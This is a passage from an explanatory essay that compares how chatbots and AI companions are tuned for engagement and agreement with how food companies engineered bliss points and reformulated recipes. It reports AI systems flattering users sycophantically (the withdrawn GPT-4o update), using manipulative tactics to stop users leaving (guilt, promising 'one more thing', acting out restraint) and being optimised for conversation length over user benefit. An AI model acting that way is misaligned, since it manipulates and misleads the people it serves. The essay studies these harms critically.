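Satisfaction rises steeply from the objective version to the default and then levels off. The last three versions did not differ by a statistically significant amount, though with about 50 people per version the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The objective version may also have scored lower because of its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. People exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, though the experiment limited them to seven exchanges per topic.

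How harmful a sycophantic chatbot appears also depends on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version looks harmless compared with no chatbot, but it leaves the two sides about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their ordinary chatbot does. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their results cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot made people less willing to apologise or the critical one made them more willing. Ibrahim's team ran an additional experiment on interpersonal conflict with 1,099 people, using a neutral comparison. After a single conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The experiment did not measure willingness to apologise, but its results suggest that the critical chatbot produced part of Cheng's effect.

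Subject matter probably plays a part too. Someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus loses money by following bad advice, while someone who wants to feel better about a quarrel may never find out that the advice was bad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this, using three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. It measures the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Overall, this margin was between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. But in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on replies to their own questions, the margin reached 23.4 points when the user had made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim. In the other two collections, which relied on recruited annotators,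 it was 3.4 and −2.3 points. People may favour agreement most when the quarrel is their own, but the evidence for this comes from only one of the three datasets.

The measures also differ. A choice between chatbots shows how many people prefer one, and a rating shows by how much. If most people found the sycophantic chatbot slightly better, it could win 55% of choices with an average rating barely above the others'. Ibrahim's participants also tried all three chatbots on the same problem, which made differences easier to notice than for Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who judged each chatbot after a different task.

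The experiments on personal problems are more relevant to AI companions, but they do not test chatbots that flatter users more than today's assistants do.

### Whether demand is what made models sycophantic

Even if users like agreement, that may not be why chatbots agree with them. The usual explanation is preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards replies that people rate highly. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open model families whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example conversations, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

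This counts against the simplest version of the sugar analogy, in which users' votes gradually make chatbots more agreeable. User demand could still matter, because developers choose the example conversations and may choose ones they expect users to like. The three models were also small research models, and a company that trains a companion on its own customers' behaviour could get a different result.

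### Warmer models that may not be more sycophantic

Trends in released models could show whether competition is increasing sycophancy. The 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann studied showed no clear rise in sycophancy after 2024. Even if the slight upward trend in their data is real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version in the experiment. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), newer models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed much less often than ChatGPT-3.5 had, and took a neutral position more often. But relationship-seeking rose clearly in the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues tested.

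Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can be warm without arguing one-sidedly. It can say it is excited to hear from someone and then give a balanced account of index funds. The studies also cover different periods. Kirk's begins in 2023, and Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Conlon and Schwardmann told every model to be friendly and brief, which may have hidden differences in how the models behave by default.

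Warmth and sycophancy tend to move together unless someone separates them. When Kirk's team steered a model towards warmth, its sycophancy score also rose. If models have been getting warmer without becoming more sycophantic, developers have probably been working specifically to limit sycophancy, and a companion maker might not make the same effort.

Both surveys also tested models without giving them any information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points. Companions typically keep such information, so they may be more sycophantic in use than the same models are in tests without it.

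### What a peak in demand means for competition

If users most prefer moderately sycophantic chatbots, competition limits sycophancy rather than increasing it endlessly. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, which fits this pattern.

How firm the limit is depends on how sharply users' liking falls beyond it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants penalised extra sycophancy only slightly. Naveed and Fain's did not measurably penalise it, like the pudding tasters whose liking levelled off as the sugar increased. Where liking levels off, users' preferences give a company no reason to add or remove flattery. The limit may also vary between people and topics, and a companion that adapts to its user can adjust its flattery to match, even if the limit is high after a particular quarrel.

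A peak in demand also doesn't show where benefit peaks. Suppose that a chatbot's sycophancy, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, that its appeal is 1 − (s − 0.6)², and that its benefit to the user is 1 − (s − 0.3)². Competition for users moves *s* to 0.6, where appeal peaks at 1 and benefit is 0.91. If the company cut *s* to 0.5, appeal would fall by only 0.01, while benefit would rise by 0.05. Benefit changes more because its curve is steeper in this range, while the appeal curve is almost flat near its peak.

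The numbers are invented, and no experiment has found the level of agreeableness that benefits users most, which may differ by task. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they had used. On personal problems, the small loss of social satisfaction in Ibrahim's three-week experiment suggests that the best level for users is lower than the one most of them choose. However, a company that makes its companion even slightly less agreeable can lose many users if rival companions are nearly identical and switching is easy.

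## How food companies formulated and reformulated their products

Food companies began searching systematically for customers' bliss points in the 1970s. Some later tried to make their products healthier and lost customers. The evidence on both efforts is mainly company documents, executives' recollections and sales figures. Documents can show what a company intended, but many became public through lawsuits, so they are not a representative sample. Executives may exaggerate their successes or their regrets. Sales figures show what people bought, but not whether they bought it because of the recipe, the price or the advertising.

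### Moskowitz's method

Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who went on to advise Pepsi, Campbell's and Kraft, began with sugar water. He told the documentary maker Retro Report that he gave people about eight solutions of different strengths and asked how sweet each one was and how much they liked it. Their ratings produced the familiar bliss-point curve. For whole products, the method that Gofman and Moskowitz (2012), in *Rule Developing Experimentation*, describe works roughly like this:

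1. Choose the ingredients to vary. Companies often don't know which ones affect liking, because they have never varied them systematically.
2. Make prototypes. Each ingredient needs at least three levels, since two cannot reveal a peak between them. Three ingredients at three levels allow 27 combinations, but a well-chosen 15 are enough. It helps if some taste bad, so that the developer learns where the limits are.
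3. Have people taste the prototypes and rate them.
4. Fit an equation that predicts liking from the ingredients.
5. Use the equation to find the best-liked recipe, either for everyone or for each group of tasters with similar preferences.

Suppose that tasters give a drink 60 points out of 100 at 8% sweetness, 72 at 10% and 64 at 12%. If *x* is −1, 0 and 1 at those three levels, the curve through the ratings is:

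liking = 72 + 2x − 10x²

The curve peaks where its slope, 2 − 20x, is zero, which is at x = 0.1, or 10.2% sweetness. A company that had tested only 8% and 12% would have concluded that sweeter is better. With several ingredients, the equation also needs a term for each pair, because the best amount of sugar may depend on the amount of vanilla.

Pepsi hired Moskowitz in the 1970s to find the right sweetness for Diet Pepsi, somewhere between 8% and 12%. According to *The Ketchup Conundrum* (Gladwell, 2004), Moskowitz made batches a quarter of a percentage point apart and gave them to hundreds of people, but the ratings showed no pattern. He eventually decided that people preferred different levels of sweetness. If half of them like 9% best and half like 11%, a company that aims for the average will make a 10% drink that neither group likes best.

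He used this idea for Campbell's, whose Prego spaghetti sauce was losing to Ragú in 1986. He and the company's kitchens made 45 sauces that differed in sweetness, spiciness, thickness and other traits. People in four cities each ate eight to ten small bowls over two hours and rated them from 1 to 100. Most tasters fell into three groups, who liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra-chunky. The plain group's best recipe scored 78 with that group, 67 with the spicy group and 57 with the extra-chunky group. The spicy group's best recipe scored 82 with that group and 68 with the plain group. If the plain and spicy groups were the same size, selling each its own best recipe instead of selling both the plain group's recipe would raise their average rating from 72.5 to 80.

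No supermarket sold an extra-chunky sauce at the time. Prego launched one around 1990, and Gladwell reports that the category was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand over the next decade. This is good evidence that the tests found an unmet demand, though advertising and shelf space must have helped too. The method has had no such success in ketchup. The makers of dozens of gourmet ketchups have looked for a group of customers who want something different, but Heinz's share of the market kept growing.

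*The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes how the owner of Dr Pepper asked Moskowitz for a cherry-vanilla version in 2004. His firm prepared 61 formulas and ran 3,904 tastings, or 64 per formula, with a five-minute rest between sips. As the amount of the main flavouring increased, tasters' liking rose and then fell, but it changed fairly little near the peak. The company could therefore use 1.69 millilitres instead of 2 without making the drink less appealing. Moskowitz's colleague said this would save millions of dollars.

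That flat top also matters for health. A company at its upper end can remove some of an ingredient without making the product less appealing, and here the company had a financial reason to do so. Optimization can therefore mean using less of an ingredient. But a company that has already cut back to the lower end to save money can't cut further without losing appeal.

People don't necessarily eat a lot of the foods they like in a taste test. The US Army had hired Moskowitz early in his career because soldiers were leaving their rations half-eaten. The soldiers liked turkey tetrazzini but quickly tired of it, while they could eat lots of white bread, though it never excited them. Moss argues that the industry learned from this to avoid any single dominant flavour that would signal the brain to stop eating. Frito-Lay, the maker of Doritos and Cheetos, spent up to $30 million a year on research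 into crunch, aroma and "mouth feel". Its researchers found that people like a chip that snaps under about four pounds of pressure per square inch.

The food scientist Steven Witherly told Moss that because Cheetos melt so quickly, the brain registers no calories and people can keep eating. This fits the Wageningen finding that people eat more when food is soft, but Witherly was explaining why the finished product works, not what its designers intended. The records clearly show that companies tuned food to be liked, but contain much less direct evidence that they tuned it to be eaten past the point of enjoyment.

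### Lunchables and the tobacco companies

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, bought General Foods in 1985 and later merged it with Kraft. *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food* (Schmidt, 2026) uses previously undisclosed company documents to trace how Philip Morris developed Lunchables, trays of crackers, processed meat and cheese for children's lunches. Schmidt finds that a main reason for buying food companies was to share research between tobacco and food. *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026) reports that when the food designers could not make a low-fat version of Lunchables taste good, they turned to the company's tobacco scientists and recorded tasters' brain waves.

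These documents are strong evidence that Philip Morris set out to maximise the product's appeal, but weaker evidence that cigarette science made it a success. General Foods was already developing Lunchables when Philip Morris took over. The low-fat version, which drew most directly on tobacco research, tasted worse than the original and sold poorly, and Moss reports that the company soon dropped it.

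Bob Drane, who led the project, gave Moss a more mundane account of the original. Mothers in his focus groups complained about the morning rush. His team chose crackers because bread would not keep for two months, and gave up on fresh carrots for much the same reason. In *When Preservation Becomes Persuasion*, an article for an advocacy group, Dinerstein likewise argues that preservation, price and distribution shaped the product along with the pursuit of profit. Sales of the trays reached $218 million in the first year, but the price did not yet cover their cost.

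In *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023) used industry documents to identify brands that tobacco companies owned. They then used US Department of Agriculture nutrition data to see which foods met the hyper-palatable thresholds. The study covered 105 tobacco-owned foods and 587 others between 1988 and 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to meet the threshold for fat and salt, and 80% more likely to meet the one for carbohydrate and salt.

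Researchers cannot infer a strategy from the foods' composition alone, although the study's title implies one. Fazzino told the University of Kansas, in *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*, that the data could not settle the question of intent. Philip Morris owned Kraft cheese and Oscar Mayer bologna, and its rival R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco, which makes crackers. Cheese and bologna are fatty and salty, and crackers are starchy and salty, whoever owns them. A tobacco company's foods could have scored high because it bought such brands, even if it never changed a recipe. To show that owners changed the food, researchers would need to track the same products before and after the takeover and compare them with similar products that did not change hands.

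Both of the differences that Fazzino and colleagues report in the summary of their study involve salt, and neither involves sugar. *The battle over "food addiction"* (2025) nonetheless cites the study as showing that tobacco companies raised the sugar content of products to make people eat more.

By 2018, hyper-palatable foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. More than 57% of foods met the threshold for fat and salt. Rivals may have copied successful recipes, which would fit the claim that competition rewards tuning, or all the companies may have been responding to the same tastes. In December 2025, San Francisco filed a lawsuit that, as Ludwig describes it, alleges that several large companies colluded to make food that exploits human biology. The case may force them to release more documents, which could provide better evidence.

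### Why nobody wanted to go first

In April 1999 the heads of 11 large American food companies met in Minneapolis to discuss obesity. Michael Mudd, a vice president of Kraft, compared their industry's position to the tobacco industry's and proposed that they use less salt, sugar and fat, perhaps through industry-wide limits. According to three people who were there, Stephen Sanger of General Mills replied that people buy what tastes good and that he would not change recipes that sold. His reply effectively ended the meeting. No written record of it exists, and Sanger declined to speak to Moss.

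Geoffrey Bible, a former chief executive of Philip Morris, told Moss that if his company put less sugar and salt in its food, people would buy less of it and "the competitor will get our market". Economists would call this a coordination problem. The table gives invented profits for a soup company, depending on how much salt it and its only rival use.

| | Rival keeps salt | Rival cuts salt |
|---|---|---|
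| **Company keeps salt** | 10 | 13 |
| **Company cuts salt** | 7 | 9.5 |

The company earns more by keeping its salt, whatever the rival does. If both cut, each earns 9.5, slightly less than before, because some customers give up soup for something else. So the two would agree to cut only if doing nothing might cost them more than 0.5, for example because a government might otherwise tax soup. After agreeing, either could gain 3.5 by secretly putting the salt back. The agreement therefore needs someone to check the recipes and a penalty of more than 3.5 for cheating.

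Campbell's was the first to cut sodium on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Denise Morrison* (2008) reports that the company had changed more than 85 soup recipes since 2006. By August 2008 it expected 48 varieties to contain 480 milligrams of sodium per serving and qualify as "healthy" under US labelling rules. Its Select Harvest soups had started at about 700 to 800 milligrams, so reaching 480 required cutting sodium by 31–40%.

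In July 2011 the company reversed course and raised the sodium in all 31 Select Harvest soups to 650 milligrams to improve their taste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Campbell’s to add salt back into Select Harvest soups* (2011). The share price rose 1.3% after the announcement. The soups still had 7–19% less sodium than at the start, and the company kept 90 lower-sodium soups on sale, according to the Campbell Soup Company's *Campbell continues to provide consumers with an array of lower sodium choices* (2011).

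Campbell's decision to add back sodium is weaker evidence that health doesn't sell than people often claim. FoodNavigator-USA's *Campbell's to add back sodium to combat soup sales slump* (2011) reports that the company's main soup business had been shrinking for years, and that it announced additional investment alongside the sodium increase, including about $100 million more for marketing. Nobody ran a test that separated the effect of salt from everything else. The case does show that executives believed cutting salt had hurt sales, and that no common rule prevented them from acting on that belief.

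Smaller companies have learned the same lesson with smaller losses. In FoodNavigator-USA's *The uncomfortable truth about Campbell's salt u-turn* (2011), Paul Newberry, co-founder of a British fruit snack maker, recalls launching pure fruit desserts with added vitamin C on nutritionists' advice. Two supermarket chains stocked them, but hardly anyone bought them, and Newberry lost £200,000.

### Taking out fat and adding sugar

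Some healthier recipes did sell, at least for a while. Nabisco launched SnackWell's low-fat and fat-free biscuits in 1992, when Americans worried more about fat than about sugar. Sales reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year by the middle of the decade, then fell as the fashion for low-fat food faded. The biscuits had less fat than ordinary ones but plenty of sugar and almost as many calories. If an ordinary biscuit has 60 calories and the low-fat version has 50, someone who eats six of the low-fat biscuits because they seem harmless takes in 300 calories, the same as from five ordinary ones.

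This kind of compensation became known as the "SnackWell effect". The brand's sales don't show how common it was, because they don't record what buyers would have eaten instead. But companies have counted on something similar. In 2010 Frito-Lay told investors it was working on a new form of salt that could reduce the sodium in its snacks by 40%. Its chief executive, Al Carey, said this would give baby boomers "permission to snack". People could then eat more chips, taking in more calories and reducing their salt intake by less than the label suggests.

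A food company can keep a product's healthy image without cutting its sugar. By 1999, General Mills' Yoplait yogurt had twice as much sugar per serving as the company's marshmallow cereal Lucky Charms, yet shoppers regarded it as wholesome, and it brought in more than $500 million a year.

Tobacco companies had sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who were worried about their health. Fazzino told NPR, in *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (2026), that these companies developed reduced-fat foods expressly to keep customers who might otherwise stop buying. In an interview for The Examination's *A researcher explains how Big Tobacco engineered Lunchables to target kids* (2026), Schmidt describes reformulation in general as a way to protect market share. That motive doesn't make a new recipe worse, but it does mean that a company will tend to change whatever customers are worried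 about at the time, which may not be what makes them overeat.

### Britain's salt targets

In 2003, Britain's Food Standards Agency began pressing companies to use less salt, and in 2006 it published voluntary targets for about 85 kinds of food. Government surveys tracked adults' salt intake by measuring sodium in urine, which is more reliable than asking people what they ate. Average intake fell about 15%, from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011. The salt content of packaged bread fell by about a fifth over roughly the same period. A public information campaign ran alongside the targets, so recipe changes may not explain the whole drop in intake.

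Gradual change probably helped. Dwight Riskey, who later worked for Frito-Lay, had been on a Philadelphia research team that found people lose their taste for heavy salting if they avoid salty food for long enough, so the bliss point for salt can change. If every brand of bread uses slightly less salt each year, customers can get used to it, and those who don't have no saltier loaf to switch to. Campbell's removed a third or more of the salt from some soups within a few years, while its rivals were free to keep theirs. Kraft was more cautious with Lunchables. By 2011 it had cut salt, sugar and fat across the range by about 10%, in steps small enough that customers were less likely to notice.

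Britain's progress did not last. In 2011 the government moved salt reduction into a looser partnership with industry, and in 2018–19 average intake was 8.4 grams a day, well above the official limit of 6 grams. The timing suggests that companies had responded to pressure from a regulator and eased off when that pressure weakened, but progress may instead have stalled because they had already made the easiest cuts.

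Finland started from a higher salt intake and required warnings by law on very salty foods. By 2007, its consumption had fallen by a third. Pressure can also lead companies to resist. When American campaigners wanted regulators to reclassify salt as a risky additive in the late 1970s, Frito-Lay assigned its scientists to defend it. Robert Lin, the company's chief scientist at the time, later showed Moss the memos.

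### Britain's sugar programme

In 2016 the British government asked companies to cut the sugar in foods that children eat a lot of by 20% by 2020. The final report, the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), found a cut of 3.5% in food from shops and 0.2% in food from cafés and restaurants. The shop figures varied widely:

| Category | Change in sugar per 100 g | Change in tonnes of sugar sold |
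|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | −14.9% | −11.3% |
| Yogurts | −13.5% | −18.4% |
| Sweet spreads and sauces | −10.1% | +24.5% |
| Chocolate | −0.9% | +26.9% |
| All categories | −3.5% | +7.1% |

The first column is an average weighted by sales, so it can fall without any company changing a recipe. If two spreads with 30 and 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams sell equally well, the average is 20 grams. If the sweeter one drops to a quarter of sales, the average falls to 15. Something like this happened in Britain, where most of the fall in the average for spreads came from people buying more peanut butter.

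The total amount of sugar sold rose because people bought 8.1% more of these foods by weight. Part of that increase came from people stocking up and eating at home during the pandemic, but the government could not say how much. It also could not test whether the smaller changes were statistically significant. The two totals imply that a tonne of food from these categories contained only about 1% less sugar in 2020 than in 2015. That is less than the headline 3.5% reduction, probably because sales of sweet foods such as chocolate grew fastest.

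Sugar is harder to remove than salt. It makes up much of the weight of a biscuit or a chocolate bar, so a company has to replace it with something else, while bread with less salt needs no filler. Yogurt and cereal are easier to change than chocolate, and they had the largest sugar cuts apart from the peanut butter effect.

The programme's design was also weak. Public Health England's *Sugar Reduction* (2017) set guidelines for each category but allowed individual products to exceed them as long as the category improved overall. A company could therefore leave its rivals to cut sugar. The government published each category's progress, but this could not make up for the lack of a penalty. The British Dietetic Association said in *Urgent action needed to reduce sugar intake* (2020) that the programme needed "more teeth".

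Average sugar in the soft drinks covered by a tax fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020. Packaged milk drinks were exempt from the tax and had only a voluntary goal of a 20% cut by 2021, but their sugar fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020. In milkshakes sold in open cups by cafés and restaurants, sugar rose by 12.7%. Makers of packaged milk drinks knew that the government could end their exemption, which may be why they cut sugar by much more than biscuit makers did. But milk drinks may be easier to change than biscuits, so this evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that a credible threat of a tax helps.

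### Taste, price and convenience

The industry says it gives people what they want at a price they can afford. The Consumer Brands Association, which represents American food makers, told NPR that its members supply "safe, affordable and convenient products". There is also evidence for this from food companies' own research. Drane's focus groups talked about time more than taste. Riskey found that baby boomers were eating more salty snacks as they aged, contrary to Frito-Lay's expectations, and thought this was because they were skipping meals. Both men worked for companies with an interest in that explanation, but they reached it while trying to sell more food rather than defend it in public.

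The effect of price is harder to isolate. One of the gourmet ketchups that failed to take much of Heinz's business had a quarter of the sugar and cost three times as much, so either could have put shoppers off. But Grey Poupon mustard sold well at $3.99 when the standard brand cost $1.49, helped by a famous advertisement with two Rolls-Royces. After Campbell's restored its salt, the campaigner Michael Jacobson asked why it did not improve the flavour with more and better tomatoes or chicken. Those might have worked, but they cost much more than salt.

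Schmidt replies that shoppers have little real choice, because 70% of packaged food in grocery stores is ultra-processed and a few multinationals dominate the supply. Schmidt proposes, among other remedies, breaking up those companies. That could lower prices, but in Bible's account competition stops a company from cutting sugar. If Bible is right, more rivals would make voluntary restraint harder and industry-wide limits more important.

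Since 2025, companies have also had to respond to customers who want less food because they take appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In January 2025 the American company Conagra began labelling 26 of its Healthy Choice frozen meals "GLP-1 friendly", after the hormone that these drugs imitate, and promoted them as high in protein and low in calories. Later that year Danone launched a high-protein yogurt drink for people losing weight. These products support the industry's claim that it follows demand. Like Campbell's lower-sodium range, they also give worried customers another option without changing the recipes of the best-selling snacks.

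## How deployed companion products have been tuned

Moskowitz had to recruit tasters for every product. A companion app records how each user reacts to every reply, so its maker can continuously test versions of the companion on ordinary customers to find the best one. The evidence that makers do this comes from company experiments, outside audits and public incidents, so it overrepresents companies that published their methods or got into trouble.

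### Chai's reward models

The most detailed account from a companion maker is more than three years old. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research tuned the chatbot in its companion app, Chai:

1. Start with a language model. Chai used GPT-J, an open model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.
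2. Log users' reactions. For each reply, Chai recorded how many more messages the user sent and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.
3. Turn the reactions into labels. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would count as engaging and the last two would not.
4. Train a reward model, here a much smaller language model, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
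5. Generate four replies to each message, score them and send the one with the highest score.
6. Run an A/B test against the same chatbot without the reward model. Chai compared conversation length first, then tracked how many new users came back over 30 days.

The labels are crude, since someone who stops chatting because their bus has arrived makes two good replies look bad. Over millions of conversations, such accidents should largely cancel out, but the reward model will learn to favour any kind of reply that makes it awkward to leave.

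Chai compared three reward models over 30 days. The table shows the change relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%.

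The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected roughly doubled the gain in retention but barely lengthened conversations. That result suits a company funded by subscriptions better than one funded by advertising.

Training on what users said they liked worked less well. Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Using a reward model that predicted four-star ratings made conversations only 1.2% longer, which could easily be chance. This is unsurprising because conversation length reflects what users do more than what they say they like, but it shows why a company that wants longer conversations would train on behaviour instead of ratings.

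Irvine and colleagues report in their summary that conversations became up to 70% longer. In their detailed results, the largest gain from a reward model alone is about 51%, and the paper still has placeholders for some numbers. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but nearly every version they tested increased use.

Adding training data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. Apps with more users can collect more data and therefore tune their chatbots better. Generating more candidate replies also helped, but twice as many replies took twice as much computation, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

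Chai's follow-up paper in January, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), describes a chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. In live tests it kept users more engaged than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, with about a twentieth of the computing. On its own, each small model did worse than GPT-3.5, so variety seems to have helped, much as a mix of flavours keeps people eating. But Chai also used its reward model to choose the small models' replies, and apparently did not do this for GPT-3.5.

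Neither paper measured whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer, and infer that longer conversations mean a better product. The host in Kleinberg's example makes the same inference about the potato chips.

Like Chai, the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025). Companion makers rarely publish A/B test results, and Chai's papers do not show how it tunes its app today, so outsiders mostly have to judge current products by how they behave.

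### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave, a behaviour that directly affects session length. Julian De Freitas and two colleagues had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the companion's next reply.

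A reply counted as manipulative if it used any of six tactics. It could suggest that the user was leaving too soon (the most common tactic), hint at something the user would miss, imply that leaving would hurt the companion, press the user for an answer, ignore the goodbye, or act out physical restraint. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

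Each conversation in the audit started afresh, so the results show how companions treat new users and may understate or overstate what long-term users see. The audit also covers only conversations with a goodbye. In the researchers' logs, only 12% of conversations with Flourish and 23% with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained one, though the share exceeded half among long conversations.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

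| Companion's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective, promising one more thing, kept them an extra 82 seconds on average. That is short, but it could add up for someone who chats every day.

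People stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. This resembles wanting without liking, although curiosity about a single sentence is far from craving. The other tactics worked partly through anger, which made people send more messages but not stay longer. In 250 conversations where people had written back, three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving and many replied only to be polite, though an engagement log would count all these replies as use.

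Acting out restraint or pleading made people much more inclined to quit, but promising one more thing did not. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one. The evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on staying, because people were judging a fictional app they had never used. In a 2026 talk, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas added that people who suspected manipulation were less drawn in by curiosity. If so, the promise of one more thing could become less effective with repetition.

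The audit cannot show that anyone designed these replies. They could come from a company's instructions, from training on engagement, or from stories in the training data in which characters beg each other to stay. Chai complicates the second explanation because it had openly trained a chatbot to keep conversations going, yet its app used these tactics the least of the five apps. Its reward model may have filtered them out because users rejected such replies, or the company may have changed its methods by 2025.

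### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case of tuning gone wrong involves a general assistant. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew it days later. The company describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, also describe it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

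OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

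OpenAI then A/B tested several candidate versions on a small number of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers chose the A/B results over the team's judgement and finished releasing HH on April 25.

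The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who looked at the conversations noticed a problem that the usage data did not show.

Users began complaining almost at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Vocal users hated a model that A/B testers had liked. The testers may have seen too little of it to tire of the flattery, or the people who complained may have been a minority. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Moskowitz had likewise concluded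 that no single version of Diet Pepsi could suit everyone.

The rollback was partial. OpenAI restored a version from March, although chief executive Sam Altman had said the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Flattery and useful improvements came in the same updates, so ordinary users could not choose one without the other.

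The market therefore limits sycophancy, but it stopped only the most conspicuous version. The milder version remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users fell into delusions or talked to ChatGPT about suicide during the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, and three of those people died. These cases show that the danger was serious, but they can't show how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

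OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusions.

### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

OpenAI withdrew HH before users could get attached to it. Changing a companion that people have known for months or years is harder, as Replika found in 2023.

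Replika sold erotic roleplay as part of a subscription. In February 2023 the company blocked it for everyone, and companions that had played along began to say "let's change the subject". According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), about half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes how a companion called Lily Rose one day began to rebuff one of these users, a man named Butterworth, who had "married" her in the app during their three-year relationship.

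The company's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, gave safety as the reason, saying that the company couldn't yet make an unfiltered experience "really safe for everyone" (The Decoder, *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*). Italy's data protection authority had also intervened in early February. Users replied that Replika's own advertisements had promised them sexual content.

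*AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that Replika relented in March, but let only users who had signed up before February 1, 2023 switch back to the earlier version. According to Motherboard, Kuyda told users that for some of them Replika had been "the most supportive relationship" they had ever experienced.

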